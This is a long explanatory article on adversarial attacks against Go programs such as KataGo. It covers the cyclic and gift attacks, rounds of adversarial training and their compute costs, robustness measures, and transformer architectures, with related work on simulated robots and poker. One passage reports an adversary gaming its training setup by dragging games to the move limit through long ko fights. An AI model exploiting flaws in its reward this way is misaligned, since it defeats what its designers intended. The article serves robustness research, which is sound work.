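Exploiters still look more promising for this weakness than regularisation. An exploiter gains from attacking a ring that both copies of KataGo would leave alone. Regularisation might make such attacks a little more common by keeping play more random, but it does not reward the program for looking for them.

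### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all be true, and they may reinforce each other. When a network already evaluates most groups correctly, training gives it little incentive to learn a more complicated rule for rings. Both sides in self-play use that network, so neither does much to capture rings, and the games seldom reveal that its simpler rule is wrong. The adversary avoids this cycle because it learns from its own wins and doesn't have to evaluate positions the way KataGo does.

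However, they lead to different expectations about defences. If coverage is the main problem, adding ring positions to training should help with those positions and similar ones. An adaptive adversary would probably then look for a kind of ring that is still rare in training. A defence should therefore be judged by how hard it is to find the next gap, and a high win rate against the old attack is weak evidence of that.

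If the network has learned a wrong rule, a few extra examples might only teach it exceptions for particular shapes. With enough variety, training might favor learning what a closed ring is, which would fix the problem for many kinds of ring at once. A better architecture could make that rule easier to learn, so fewer examples would be enough.

The game-theoretic explanation suggests that the choice of opponents matters more than any list of positions. A program that trains on known attacks but otherwise plays only itself could still have weaknesses unrelated to rings. It might also become vulnerable to an old attack again once that attack drops out of its training data. On this account, lasting improvement needs both opponents that keep searching for new weaknesses and a way to keep the old attacks in training.

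One way to test whether a program has learned a general rule about rings is to train it on many kinds of ring and then attack it with a kind it has not seen. If it defends itself, it probably has. If it loses to a small variation that a human would hardly notice, it has probably learned only the examples.

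## Does training against the attack remove the weakness?

Training against the attack has so far removed particular attacks but not the weakness. David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's official training in December 2022, and in a study published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues put another network through nine rounds of attack and defence. In both cases the program learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against but then lost to newly trained ones, most of which still won by capturing a ring.

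### Ring positions in the official training run

Self-play almost never produces a large ring, so for positional adversarial training Wu wrote positions that already contain one and had KataGo start some of its training games from them. A game that starts with a ring half surrounded is much more likely to end with the ring being captured than one that starts from an empty board, and each capture corrects the value network's estimate that the ring was safe.

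These games made up 0.08 percent of self-play at first. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, he wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the predictions were still improving with every new network, but some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

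The original adversary soon stopped winning most of its games. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, an official network from May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 percent) without any search. The 2022 network, called Latest, had lost every game to it under the same conditions.

But the original adversary had never trained against the new network, as a real attacker could. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. It then won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

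Tseng and colleagues continued training this adversary against official networks released between August and December 2023, moving to newer ones as they came out. The resulting "continuous adversary" won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 27 percent with 65,536. That network had been through 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the one from May, measured in rows of training data.

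The continuous adversary builds almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect the adversary had to specialise in a narrow opening because the defence left fewer of them.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. They estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman with 64 visits.

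In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position. A simplified version needs only three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C. KataGo, playing White, has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. Black's stones border A and B, and White's border C.

1. White plays A. Its two stones now have one liberty left, at C.
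2. Black plays C and captures both stones. The black stone on C has one liberty, at B.
3. White wants to play B and capture that stone. But this would leave a white stone on B with A and C empty, which is the position from before White played A, so the move is illegal.

Black can now secure an eye on the points where the two stones stood. If the black group already has an eye elsewhere, it now has two and is alive. White could have kept the black group dead by connecting its stone at C.

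The gift would be pointless even without the rule, since White would only get back to where it started. KataGo also trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and keeps doing so. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so that another gift there would save a large dead group. KataGo makes that gift at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but it repeats the mistake on the left side at move 366 and eventually loses by 10.5 points.

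In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu gives an explanation similar to the one he gave for rings. Shapes like this one come up fairly often in real games, but usually the moves have been played in a different order and the gift does no harm. Go also has several versions of the repetition rule, and the choice between them affects almost no positions. One version forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. White's recapture would be legal under that version, because it would be Black's turn afterwards and it was White's turn before the gift. KataGo's evaluation should therefore depend on the version in force, but the network's outputs did not change when Wu switched versions in these positions.

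Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions the gift adversary sets up, so the ring training probably did not create this weakness. The adversary wins only against recent networks, probably because it has trouble steering older ones into those positions.

Because the trouble is only two or three moves away, the adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits.

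The adversary also learned to exploit a weakness in its own training setup. On a full-sized board, training games stopped after 900 moves and whoever was ahead won, and the adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights. At the peak, 59 percent of games reached the limit. Tseng and colleagues first counted these games as losses, which cut the share to 22 percent. They then scored them as worse than the heaviest possible loss, which cut it to zero.

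### Another fix and another attack

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the official network at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 percent. The decline was faster than in the first round of ring training, when the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall.

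Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days. The adversary began building larger, oblong rings, so they called it the big adversary. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

| Official network | Adaptive adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
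| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising figures do not show that KataGo became easier to beat. The big adversary also does better than the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, winning 35 percent of its games compared with 27 percent. It may have found a better attack. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had by chance settled on a narrow shape that further training could hardly improve.

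Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions of KataGo without a computer's help, tried all three attacks against the December 2023 network. The big cyclic attack worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. With the continuous adversary's version, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. KataGo kept detecting the danger until he made his last threat one that both cut off a valuable tail of stones and took a liberty from the ring, so that it looked like an ordinary capture.

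The gift attack worked for the human player who tried it only when KataGo did not search. For the attack to work, KataGo has to rate the area as important enough to play there but not search it so thoroughly that it finds what follows. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary can strike this balance more precisely than a person can.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Official KataGo training aims mainly at ordinary playing strength and devotes little effort to known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method on Latest, the 2022 network, which had never trained on ring positions. In each round, they trained the victim against the current adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They label the victim v and the adversary a, followed by the round number, so v9 and a9 are the final pair.

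In iterated adversarial training, the victim plays whole games against the adversary. Nobody has to write positions by hand, but each game yields less training data about rings.

The victim played 18 percent of its games against a frozen adversary and the other 82 percent against itself, to preserve its general strength. It learned only from its own moves in the adversary games but from both sides' moves in self-play, so a self-play game produced about twice as much data. The adversary's share of the data was therefore about

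0.18 / (0.18 + 2 × 0.82) = 0.099, or 10 percent.

In trials, a share of at least 20 percent often made the victim weaker at ordinary Go, and a share of 5 percent or less made it slower to learn the defence.

In each round, the victim with 256 visits per move soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary. It rarely reached 100 percent, although the adversary played very badly apart from the attack. The victim remained vulnerable when it had only 4 visits per move.

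Training against the attack could have led to an endless cycle. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had imagined an adversary that builds rings in one corner until the victim learns to avoid them there. The adversary then moves to the next corner, where the victim learns a new defence but forgets the first, and so on around the board.

Over the nine rounds, the victim did not forget how to beat earlier adversaries. With 16 or more visits, the last victim, v9, beats every earlier adversary from the original to a8. This may be partly accidental, because the victim trained on a window of recent data large enough to include games from every previous round, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned. The adversaries' old games dropped out of their training data, but later adversaries could generally still beat earlier victims.

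The adversaries all captured rings, but their style changed from round to round. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth took territory of their own and let the victim cut off a small group at its edge. The seventh and eighth used ko fights inside the ring, and the ninth settled on a small diamond of stones. To a human player these are minor variations, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all of them.

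After the ninth defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary, a9, to see whether v9 was still vulnerable. a9 won 59 percent of its games when v9 used 4,096 visits and 42 percent when v9 used 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. It also beat all the earlier victims at high visit counts. Some of them, such as v5, v6 and v8, had looked robust only because the adversaries in those rounds were weak.

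### A fresh attack on the final victim

An outside attacker would not have v1 to v8 to practise on. To simulate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues took the early checkpoint they had used for the gift attack and trained it directly against v9. The new adversary won 81 percent of its games when v9 had 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It gets v9 to build a ring held together partly by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint, normally a strong shape, is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other, and the stones stay connected.

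Once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split one of these joints. v9 replies by connecting the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. v9 could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

Another new adversary, which Tseng and colleagues call the stall adversary, started from the fully trained original one. It passes on its first few moves and then builds a distinctive kind of ring. It won 91 percent of its games against v9 when v9 used 512 visits, and 5 percent when v9 used 4,096.

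Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than v9's 512, but this does not explain their success. The atari adversary still wins 13 percent of its games without searching, and the stall adversary does as well with 64 visits as with 600.

Neither of these adversaries could reliably beat v9 at high visit counts, while a9 could. Training is too unpredictable to establish that an attacker needs access to the earlier victims to do this. For the same reason, failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence works. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against a victim with search. The atari adversary's progress had stalled when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, and they could not tell whether it had reached its limit. An adversary that started from Latest's own strong network did not improve at all in 50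 million steps.

### What attack and defence cost

The table gives the compute used to train each new adversary, in V100 GPU-days. Most of them started from an earlier adversary, so their totals include that adversary's training.

| Adversary | Victim | Total cost | New training | Total as share of victim's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 cyclic adversary | May 2023 network | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% |
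| Continuous | December 2023 network | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% |
| Gift | December 2023 network | 1,865 | 1,701 | 6% |
| Big | May 2024 network | 3,671 | 293 | 9% |
| a9 | v9 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% |
| Atari | v9 | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% |
| Stall | v9 | 2,434 | 211 | 9% |

The percentages are based on a newer estimate of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues had estimated that Latest took 15,881 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues raised this to 21,681, mainly because the volunteer run searches more deeply for each row of data. The higher estimate lowers the original adversary's share from 14 to 10 percent. The shares also fall whenever KataGo trains for longer. The big adversary took more compute in total than the 2023 adversary, but its share is smaller because the official network's training compute had risen from 25,888 to 41,511 GPU-days in a year.

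Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, so attacking took about 18 times as much compute as defending.

Both are true because the comparisons use different figures for the victim. The 282 GPU-days cover only the extra training that taught the victim to resist each attack. The percentages in the table use everything that went into v9, which Tseng and colleagues put at 28,296 GPU-days:

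| Part of v9's cost | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Latest's original self-play training | 21,681 |
| Original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Adversaries a1 to a8 | 4,110 |
| The victim's own training in nine rounds | 282 |

The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 5 percent of this total but five times the victim's 282.

A victim needs little training to resist a known attack because it already plays superhuman Go and the adversary repeatedly exposes the same few mistakes. Finding an attack takes much longer. The adversaries trained for 3.6 billion steps in total, 14 times the victims' 256 million, and each adversary step also took somewhat more compute.

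The ratio of 18 is specific to this experiment. Tseng and colleagues think a better curriculum could have saved about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round, which would have lowered the ratio to about 17. But they also stopped several later adversaries early to save computation, and training stronger ones would have taken more.

The ratio also does not mean that defenders have the advantage. They can train against an attack only after somebody has found it, and in this experiment the defenders had to find the attacks themselves. Including the compute used to train the adversaries, defending v9 took 6,615 GPU-days, 96 percent of which went into finding attacks. An outside attacker then needed 1,401 GPU-days to beat v9 at 512 visits, or 211 if the original adversary was already available.

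KataGo's official defence probably took far less compute. KataGo's training run used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network without ring training and the May 2024 network. If 0.3 percent of that went into games from ring positions, those games used about 55 GPU-days. This estimate leaves out the work of the people who found and wrote the positions and the researchers who trained the adversaries.

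### Three ways to measure robustness

Whether these defences were worth having depends on what a robust program should be able to do. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

A program is human-robust if it does not lose in ways that a person could easily prevent. To test this, imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill, who does not know what will happen later. If the human would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program, the program is not human-robust.

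Without the observer, a person could not know when to step in and would have to outplay KataGo over a whole game. The person must also act intentionally, because a beginner who makes needless captures may defeat the attack only by accident, as KataGo's early checkpoint 39 may have done.

All of the defended programs still fail against attacks that an amateur can handle. Amateurs can save a ring by capturing the weak group inside it in time, refuse to give away two stones, and avoid filling the last liberty of a large group.

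Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation needed to train a successful adversary. For a program π that uses an amount I of computation per move, the p-level is

R(π, p) is the least training computation needed to produce an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against π while using at most I units of computation per move.

Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on a program's robustness. A program beats a copy of itself half the time, so its robustness at p = 0.5 is at most the amount of training it received. If the attacker can read the program's weights, that robustness is zero, because copying them requires no training.

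When the victim uses 4,096 visits, the amount of training known to be enough for an adversary to win half its games has risen. The original adversary was winning more than half its games against the patched Latest after 750 GPU-days. The corresponding figure is 3,671 GPU-days for the May 2024 network and 7,337 for v9. This suggests that attacks now need more compute, although an attack that needs less may exist that nobody has found. The defence helped little or not at all when the victim searched less. The atari adversary was winning over 60 percent of its games against v9 using 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary reached that win rate against Latest.

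Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues had each defended program play a copy of itself that used 512 visits, and they gradually increased the program's own search. A robust program should need no more search to overcome an adversary than to overcome its copy.

The defences do well on this measure against the gift and atari adversaries, whose win rates fall sharply within a few thousand visits. The strongest cyclic adversaries stay above the baseline, so KataGo needs more search to beat them than to beat a superhuman opponent. Search still helps more than it did before. The original adversary won 72 percent of its games against Latest when Latest used ten million visits, while no adversary has won 60 percent against a defended network using 65,536 visits.

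The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength. With 4,096 visits, v9 is about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest and loses 66 percent of their games, though v9's estimated rating of 5,017 is still far above any human's. Some of the drop may have occurred because Tseng and colleagues simplified the training, leaving out handicap games, rule variations and several other features of KataGo's usual self-play. The official networks kept getting stronger while they trained on rings, but they devoted a much smaller share of their games to rings.

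### What the victims did not learn

The defended networks lost to new variations of the attack that a human would hardly notice, so they seem to have learned mostly about the kinds of ring in their training data rather than learned a general rule.

Training on some rings helped somewhat against others. The continuous adversary trained only against official networks, but the victims in the nine rounds got steadily better at resisting it up to v4. It won just 5 percent of its games against v9, which had never trained against it.

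Transfer in the other direction was much worse. Without further training, a9 won 66 percent of its games against the December 2023 official network with 256 visits and 36 percent with 4,096. That network had trained on hand-written positions for a year, but they had not prepared it for a small diamond-shaped group inside a ring.

Wu argues in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that the number of possible ring positions grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, and the result may depend on a ko or on how many liberties each group has. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces them all the time. KataGo does not seem to apply what it has learned from those fights to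 ones where a group forms a ring.

Wu thinks an adversary's training settles more or less arbitrarily on one or two of these weak points, and doesn't push it to find others because it is already winning. This would explain why each defence worked and why the next adversary always found a weakness. It is also a reason not to read much into the shapes that particular adversaries tend to use.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding each attack in the nine rounds took an average of 568 GPU-days. At that rate, finding a hundred more would take about 57,000 GPU-days, well above the total used to train the May 2024 network. So they suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, and for training methods that generalise from fewer examples.

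They also suggest letting the victim keep learning, instead of freezing it, while an adversary trains against it. The victim might then learn to counter each trick before the adversary perfected it, but nobody has tested this on the cyclic attack.

### Networks since May 2024

Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against a KataGo network later than May 2024. That month, KataGo's volunteers began producing a larger and stronger type of network, with 28 blocks and 512 channels. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would first have had to adapt their software to a new version of KataGo. Official training has continued since then and may have removed more of the weaknesses, but there are no win rates to confirm this.

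Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 does not fill this gap, since he won by ordinary play. A remark in 羊城晚报 suggests that professionals may have trouble noticing the weakness. The newspaper observed that when a program leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, its opponent can be almost certain that the program has an answer ready. In the cyclic attack, however, KataGo leaves its ring alone because it has misjudged the danger.

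In August, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) described a livestream by Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. He said that people could now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, and that researchers had discovered this by pitting a very weak program against a strong one. The report gives no game record and names no program except AlphaGo, which the public cannot play. His description closely matches what Pelrine and others did in 2023, so it is not evidence that the attack still works on current networks.

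## Does a different network architecture remove the weakness?

Training KataGo against the attack changed its training data but not its convolutional architecture. Two groups have instead tried transformers, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a pure transformer by self-play, but it still loses to the cyclic attack. A group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan built a network that combines convolution with a transformer. It defends rings much better than a purely convolutional network, but the group tested it only against the original adversary. KataGo began moving to transformers in the summer of 2026.

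### How the two designs connect the board

Information travels only one point per convolutional layer, and a block in an AlphaZero-style network has two such layers. Six blocks therefore carry information about 12 points, but opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, a six-block network has too few layers to carry information across the whole board. It may be unusually weak in capturing races and fights between very large groups, where Go networks are already weak.

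Latest has 40 blocks, or roughly 80 layers, which is more than enough to carry information across the board, so distance alone does not explain its mistakes. The network also needs a correct rule for combining that information along the way, and David Wu suspects that the rule it learned counts some of a ring's liberties more than once.

A transformer uses attention instead. Each point of the board, or each small patch, collects information from all the others in a single step. Point i computes three lists of numbers from what the network has worked out about it so far: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by a weight

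aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight is large when the key of point j matches the query of point i, however far apart the two points are. With 361 points on the board, one such step compares 361 × 361 = 130,321 pairs.

Attention could help with rings because each liberty is a separate point. The network could look up a group's liberties directly, even distant ones, without relying on totals passed between neighbouring stones. But it would still have to learn in training which stones and liberties belong to the group, and that depends on every connection between them.

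Convolution could also explain the weakness. Among the vulnerable programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all use convolutional networks, as KataGo did at the time, and the closed programs FineArt and Golaxy probably do too. But these programs also share AlphaZero-style training. To separate the two explanations, Tseng and colleagues kept the self-play and replaced the network.

### A transformer that learned by self-play

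Earlier transformer programs for Go had learned to imitate games by people or by convolutional programs, and could have learned the mistakes in those games. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs only on games it played against itself, using a recipe similar to KataGo's. The network was a 16-layer vision transformer, a type first developed for images. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3 percent of what Latest needed.

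The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional program and played worse with the same computation per move, but it played strongly with a lot of search. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's project website, reports a rating of 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, which is comparable to the best professionals and just short of superhuman.

The researchers also arranged three games against professionals, in which the transformer had 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li (4 dan). Li won the first after the transformer misplayed the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs. Unlike KataGo, the transformer had not trained on hand-made positions to fix this weakness. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game, and the transformer won by 4 points. Li's win suggests, though only weakly, that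 this weakness, too, can appear in a program without convolution.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo, and both rates are higher than it could achieve through ordinary play.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for about 409 more GPU-days. The adversary won 78 percent of its games when the transformer had 65,536 visits, twice as many as the transformer needs to play at the level of the top professionals. The new version of the attack tends to fill most of the board and to build small groups inside the ring.

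In one game on the project website, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and has finished its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounds this group and completes the ring at move 248. At move 255 it captures the inner group, which is the usual way to save a ring. But the adversary plays back into the empty space and builds a second inner group. The ring is lost by move 283, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

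Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help. He gave the groups surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so the program had to detect the danger early to escape. It resigned after 244 moves.

The transformer misjudges rings even on 11×11 boards, where a convolutional network would need only ten layers to connect opposite edges. The error therefore does not require long distances, and attention does not automatically prevent it.

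Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, and that AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general is the more likely cause. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem. The experiment also does not show whether attention makes the weakness milder, because the transformer and Latest differ in strength and amount of training as well as in architecture.

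The result also doesn't show that a transformer can be attacked with little compute relative to its own training. The adversary's total training took 2,632 GPU-days, 4.7 times as much as the transformer's. Even the additional 409 GPU-days were 73 percent of what the transformer had used. Adversaries that beat the much more heavily trained KataGo networks used between 5 and 26 percent of their victims' training compute.

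### Mixing convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the Academia Sinica group, presents a network called ResTNet. It keeps convolution for local patterns and adds attention for connections across the board, alternating convolutional blocks with transformer blocks that treat each point of the board as a separate unit.

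They first compared ways of arranging the six blocks of a network that plays on a 9 by 9 board. Each network learned from a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds of thinking time. In the table, C stands for a convolutional block and T for a transformer block.

| Order of blocks | Time per evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| CCCCCC | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
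| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |
| TCCCCT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| CCCCTT | 4.2 ms | 51.8% |
| CCTCCT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |

The pure transformer did badly partly because it is slow, which leaves it less time to search. But speed does not explain the difference between TCCCCT and CCTCCT, which run at the same speed and contain the same number of each type of block. Ju and colleagues think the network needs to extract local patterns before it combines them across the board.

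For the full-sized board, they compared a network with ten convolutional blocks to one with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Self-play would have taken too much computation, so both networks learned from a million games between people ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Go server Tygem. The mixed network won 60.9 percent of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 percent for the convolutional one.

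Ju and colleagues then tested both networks on rings from 24 of the original adversary's published games against KataGo. They added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error on the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one.

On this scale, a confident prediction of the wrong owner has an error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. The convolutional network did much worse than if it had always predicted 0, so it was often confidently wrong. The mixed network's error of 1.07 could mean either that its predictions were close to 0 for most rings, or that it was right about nearly three quarters of them and confidently wrong about the rest.

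The mixed network also did much better in actual games. Each network played 720 games against the original adversary, 30 from each of the 24 positions. The convolutional network lost 70.44 percent and the mixed one lost 23.91 percent.

The mixed network also did better on ladders, the long forced chases that earlier programs misplayed. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained only a small added output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. If this output can learn the answer, the network must already be computing something useful about ladders. On 166,500 test positions, it was right 80 percent of the time with the mixed network and 59 percent with the convolutional one. Attention seems to help with long-range patterns more generally.

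### What the ResTNet games leave open

The published margins of error on the loss rates, about 3 percentage points either way, understate the uncertainty. They are what one would expect from 720 independent games, but the games started from only 24 positions, and a network that misjudges the ring in one position may lose most of the 30 games that start from it. The gap between 70 and 24 percent is still wide enough that the mixed network probably did defend these rings better, but the result is weaker evidence about other rings.

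Every game also began with the ring already on the board, so the games test whether a network can save a ring, but not whether an adversary can get it to build one or steer it towards the kinds of ring it misjudges most.

Ju and colleagues also used the existing adversary without training it against either network. Results against a fixed attack can understate a network's weakness. The pure transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games before the adversary trained against it and 78 percent afterward, even though the transformer had 128 times as many visits in the second test. The same could happen to the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues describe the network in an earlier version of the ResTNet work as "more robust yet still vulnerable".

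The networks were also small. Ten convolutional blocks have about 20 layers, barely enough to carry information across the board and too few to carry it from one end of a long, winding group to the other. Three transformer blocks may therefore help a network this small much more than they would help one with 40 convolutional blocks.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the loss rate:

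| | Pure transformer | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Its own self-play | Games between people |
| Start of the test games | Empty board | 24 positions with a ring |
| Adversary | Trained further against this network | Original, with no further training |
| Games lost | 78% | 23.91% |

The loss rates do not show that ResTNet is more robust than the pure transformer, because the tests were so different. Tseng and colleagues found that the weakness can survive without convolution, while Ju and colleagues found that adding attention helps a network that learns from the same games, at least on their 24 positions. Attention may make errors on rings less common but still leave enough for an adversary to exploit.

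The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment never played against itself on the full-sized board, yet it was often confidently wrong about rings. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the error either, although a shallow network might make the error for reasons that would not apply to Latest.

Large rings are rare in both self-play and human games, which could explain why the transformer trained on self-play and the convolutional network trained on human games both misjudge them.

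The adversaries offer some support for this view. Each has only six convolutional blocks, yet it learns to build and capture rings because its training games are full of them. But an adversary has search to help it and needs to handle only the few kinds of ring it builds, while a defender has to recognise any ring an opponent might create.

A fairer test would be to train a convolutional network and a mixed one by self-play until they were equally strong, then train a new adversary against each for the same amount of time. If the mixed network took much longer to beat, its architecture would be the likely reason.

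### KataGo's transformers

In May 2026, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental code for training transformers, but the program that plays the games could not yet run them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to run them. KataGo's developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all previous ones. Shin Jin-seo had finished his match eight days before that release, so he probably played against a convolutional network.

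On 25 August, the developers added the first transformers to the public training run and said that self-play would soon switch to them. In September, they reported training issues and said they expected further improvement from fixing them.

The networks' ratings support the claim about strength. On 8 July, KataGo's training site listed a 40-block convolutional network as the strongest network with a reliable rating. By mid-November, a transformer called kata1-tf3-b11c768 had taken its place. In the rating games, both sides have the same number of visits, usually several hundred, which favours large, slow networks because they use more computation per visit.

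The project's page reports no test of the transformers on ring positions. Their ratings are weak evidence of how well they handle rings, because the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, which may make the same mistakes.

Even a good result on rings would not necessarily be due to the architecture, because the new networks were probably trained on some of the games that KataGo starts from ring positions. Most of the games available to them came from convolutional networks, so, unlike the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, they could have picked up some of the older networks' errors.

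## Do similar gaps appear in other systems trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers have found comparable weaknesses in simulated robots, and language models trained by reinforcement learning often do much worse in environments that differ from those they trained in. But when OpenAI trained attackers and defenders together, its language models became much harder to attack, including in settings they had not trained on. None of these experiments repeats the Go attack exactly, so how far the Go result applies to other systems depends on which features of Go made the attack possible.

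### Simulated robots

The attack on KataGo grew out of *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked simulated robots that had learned games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time, while an adversary trained to attack the runner won 86 percent. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training the adversary took less than 3 percent as many time steps as training the runner.

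To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary but lost 78 percent against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by blocking better.

The robots had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, but this did not prevent the weakness. Retraining the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Defences in Go later failed in much the same way.

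The robots also performed below human level, as Tseng and colleagues note, which left open whether more capable agents would have the same problem. Wang and colleagues add that a small change in the victim's movements is often enough to make it lose in these simulations. They attacked KataGo partly to find out whether a far more skilful victim would also be vulnerable in a game without such physical instability.

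### Poker players with missing moves

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a player's legal moves before the player chooses. A broken motor or a withdrawn software service could have a similar effect on a real system. In the experiments, which used small poker games and two grid games, the players learned by self-play while the attacker learned which moves to remove.

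The table gives the victim's average winnings per hand in versions of Leduc poker, when the victim used a small neural network.

| Cards in the deck | Situations the victim can face | All moves available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

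In the largest game, the victim lost 4.8 times as much under learned removal as under random removal. The learned attacker still did more damage when both attackers interfered equally often. In a separate test on the smallest version, Kujur had both remove moves in the same number of situations, about 65, and the victim lost 2.32 per hand to the learned attacker and 1.03 to the random one.

More training did not help the victim. With a simpler learning method, it lost 0.58 per hand when the moves first disappeared and 2.65 after both players had continued training. When the players started from scratch with those moves missing, the victim lost 2.71. Kujur interprets the continuing losses as a failure to adapt, but the attacker may have made the game impossible to play well.

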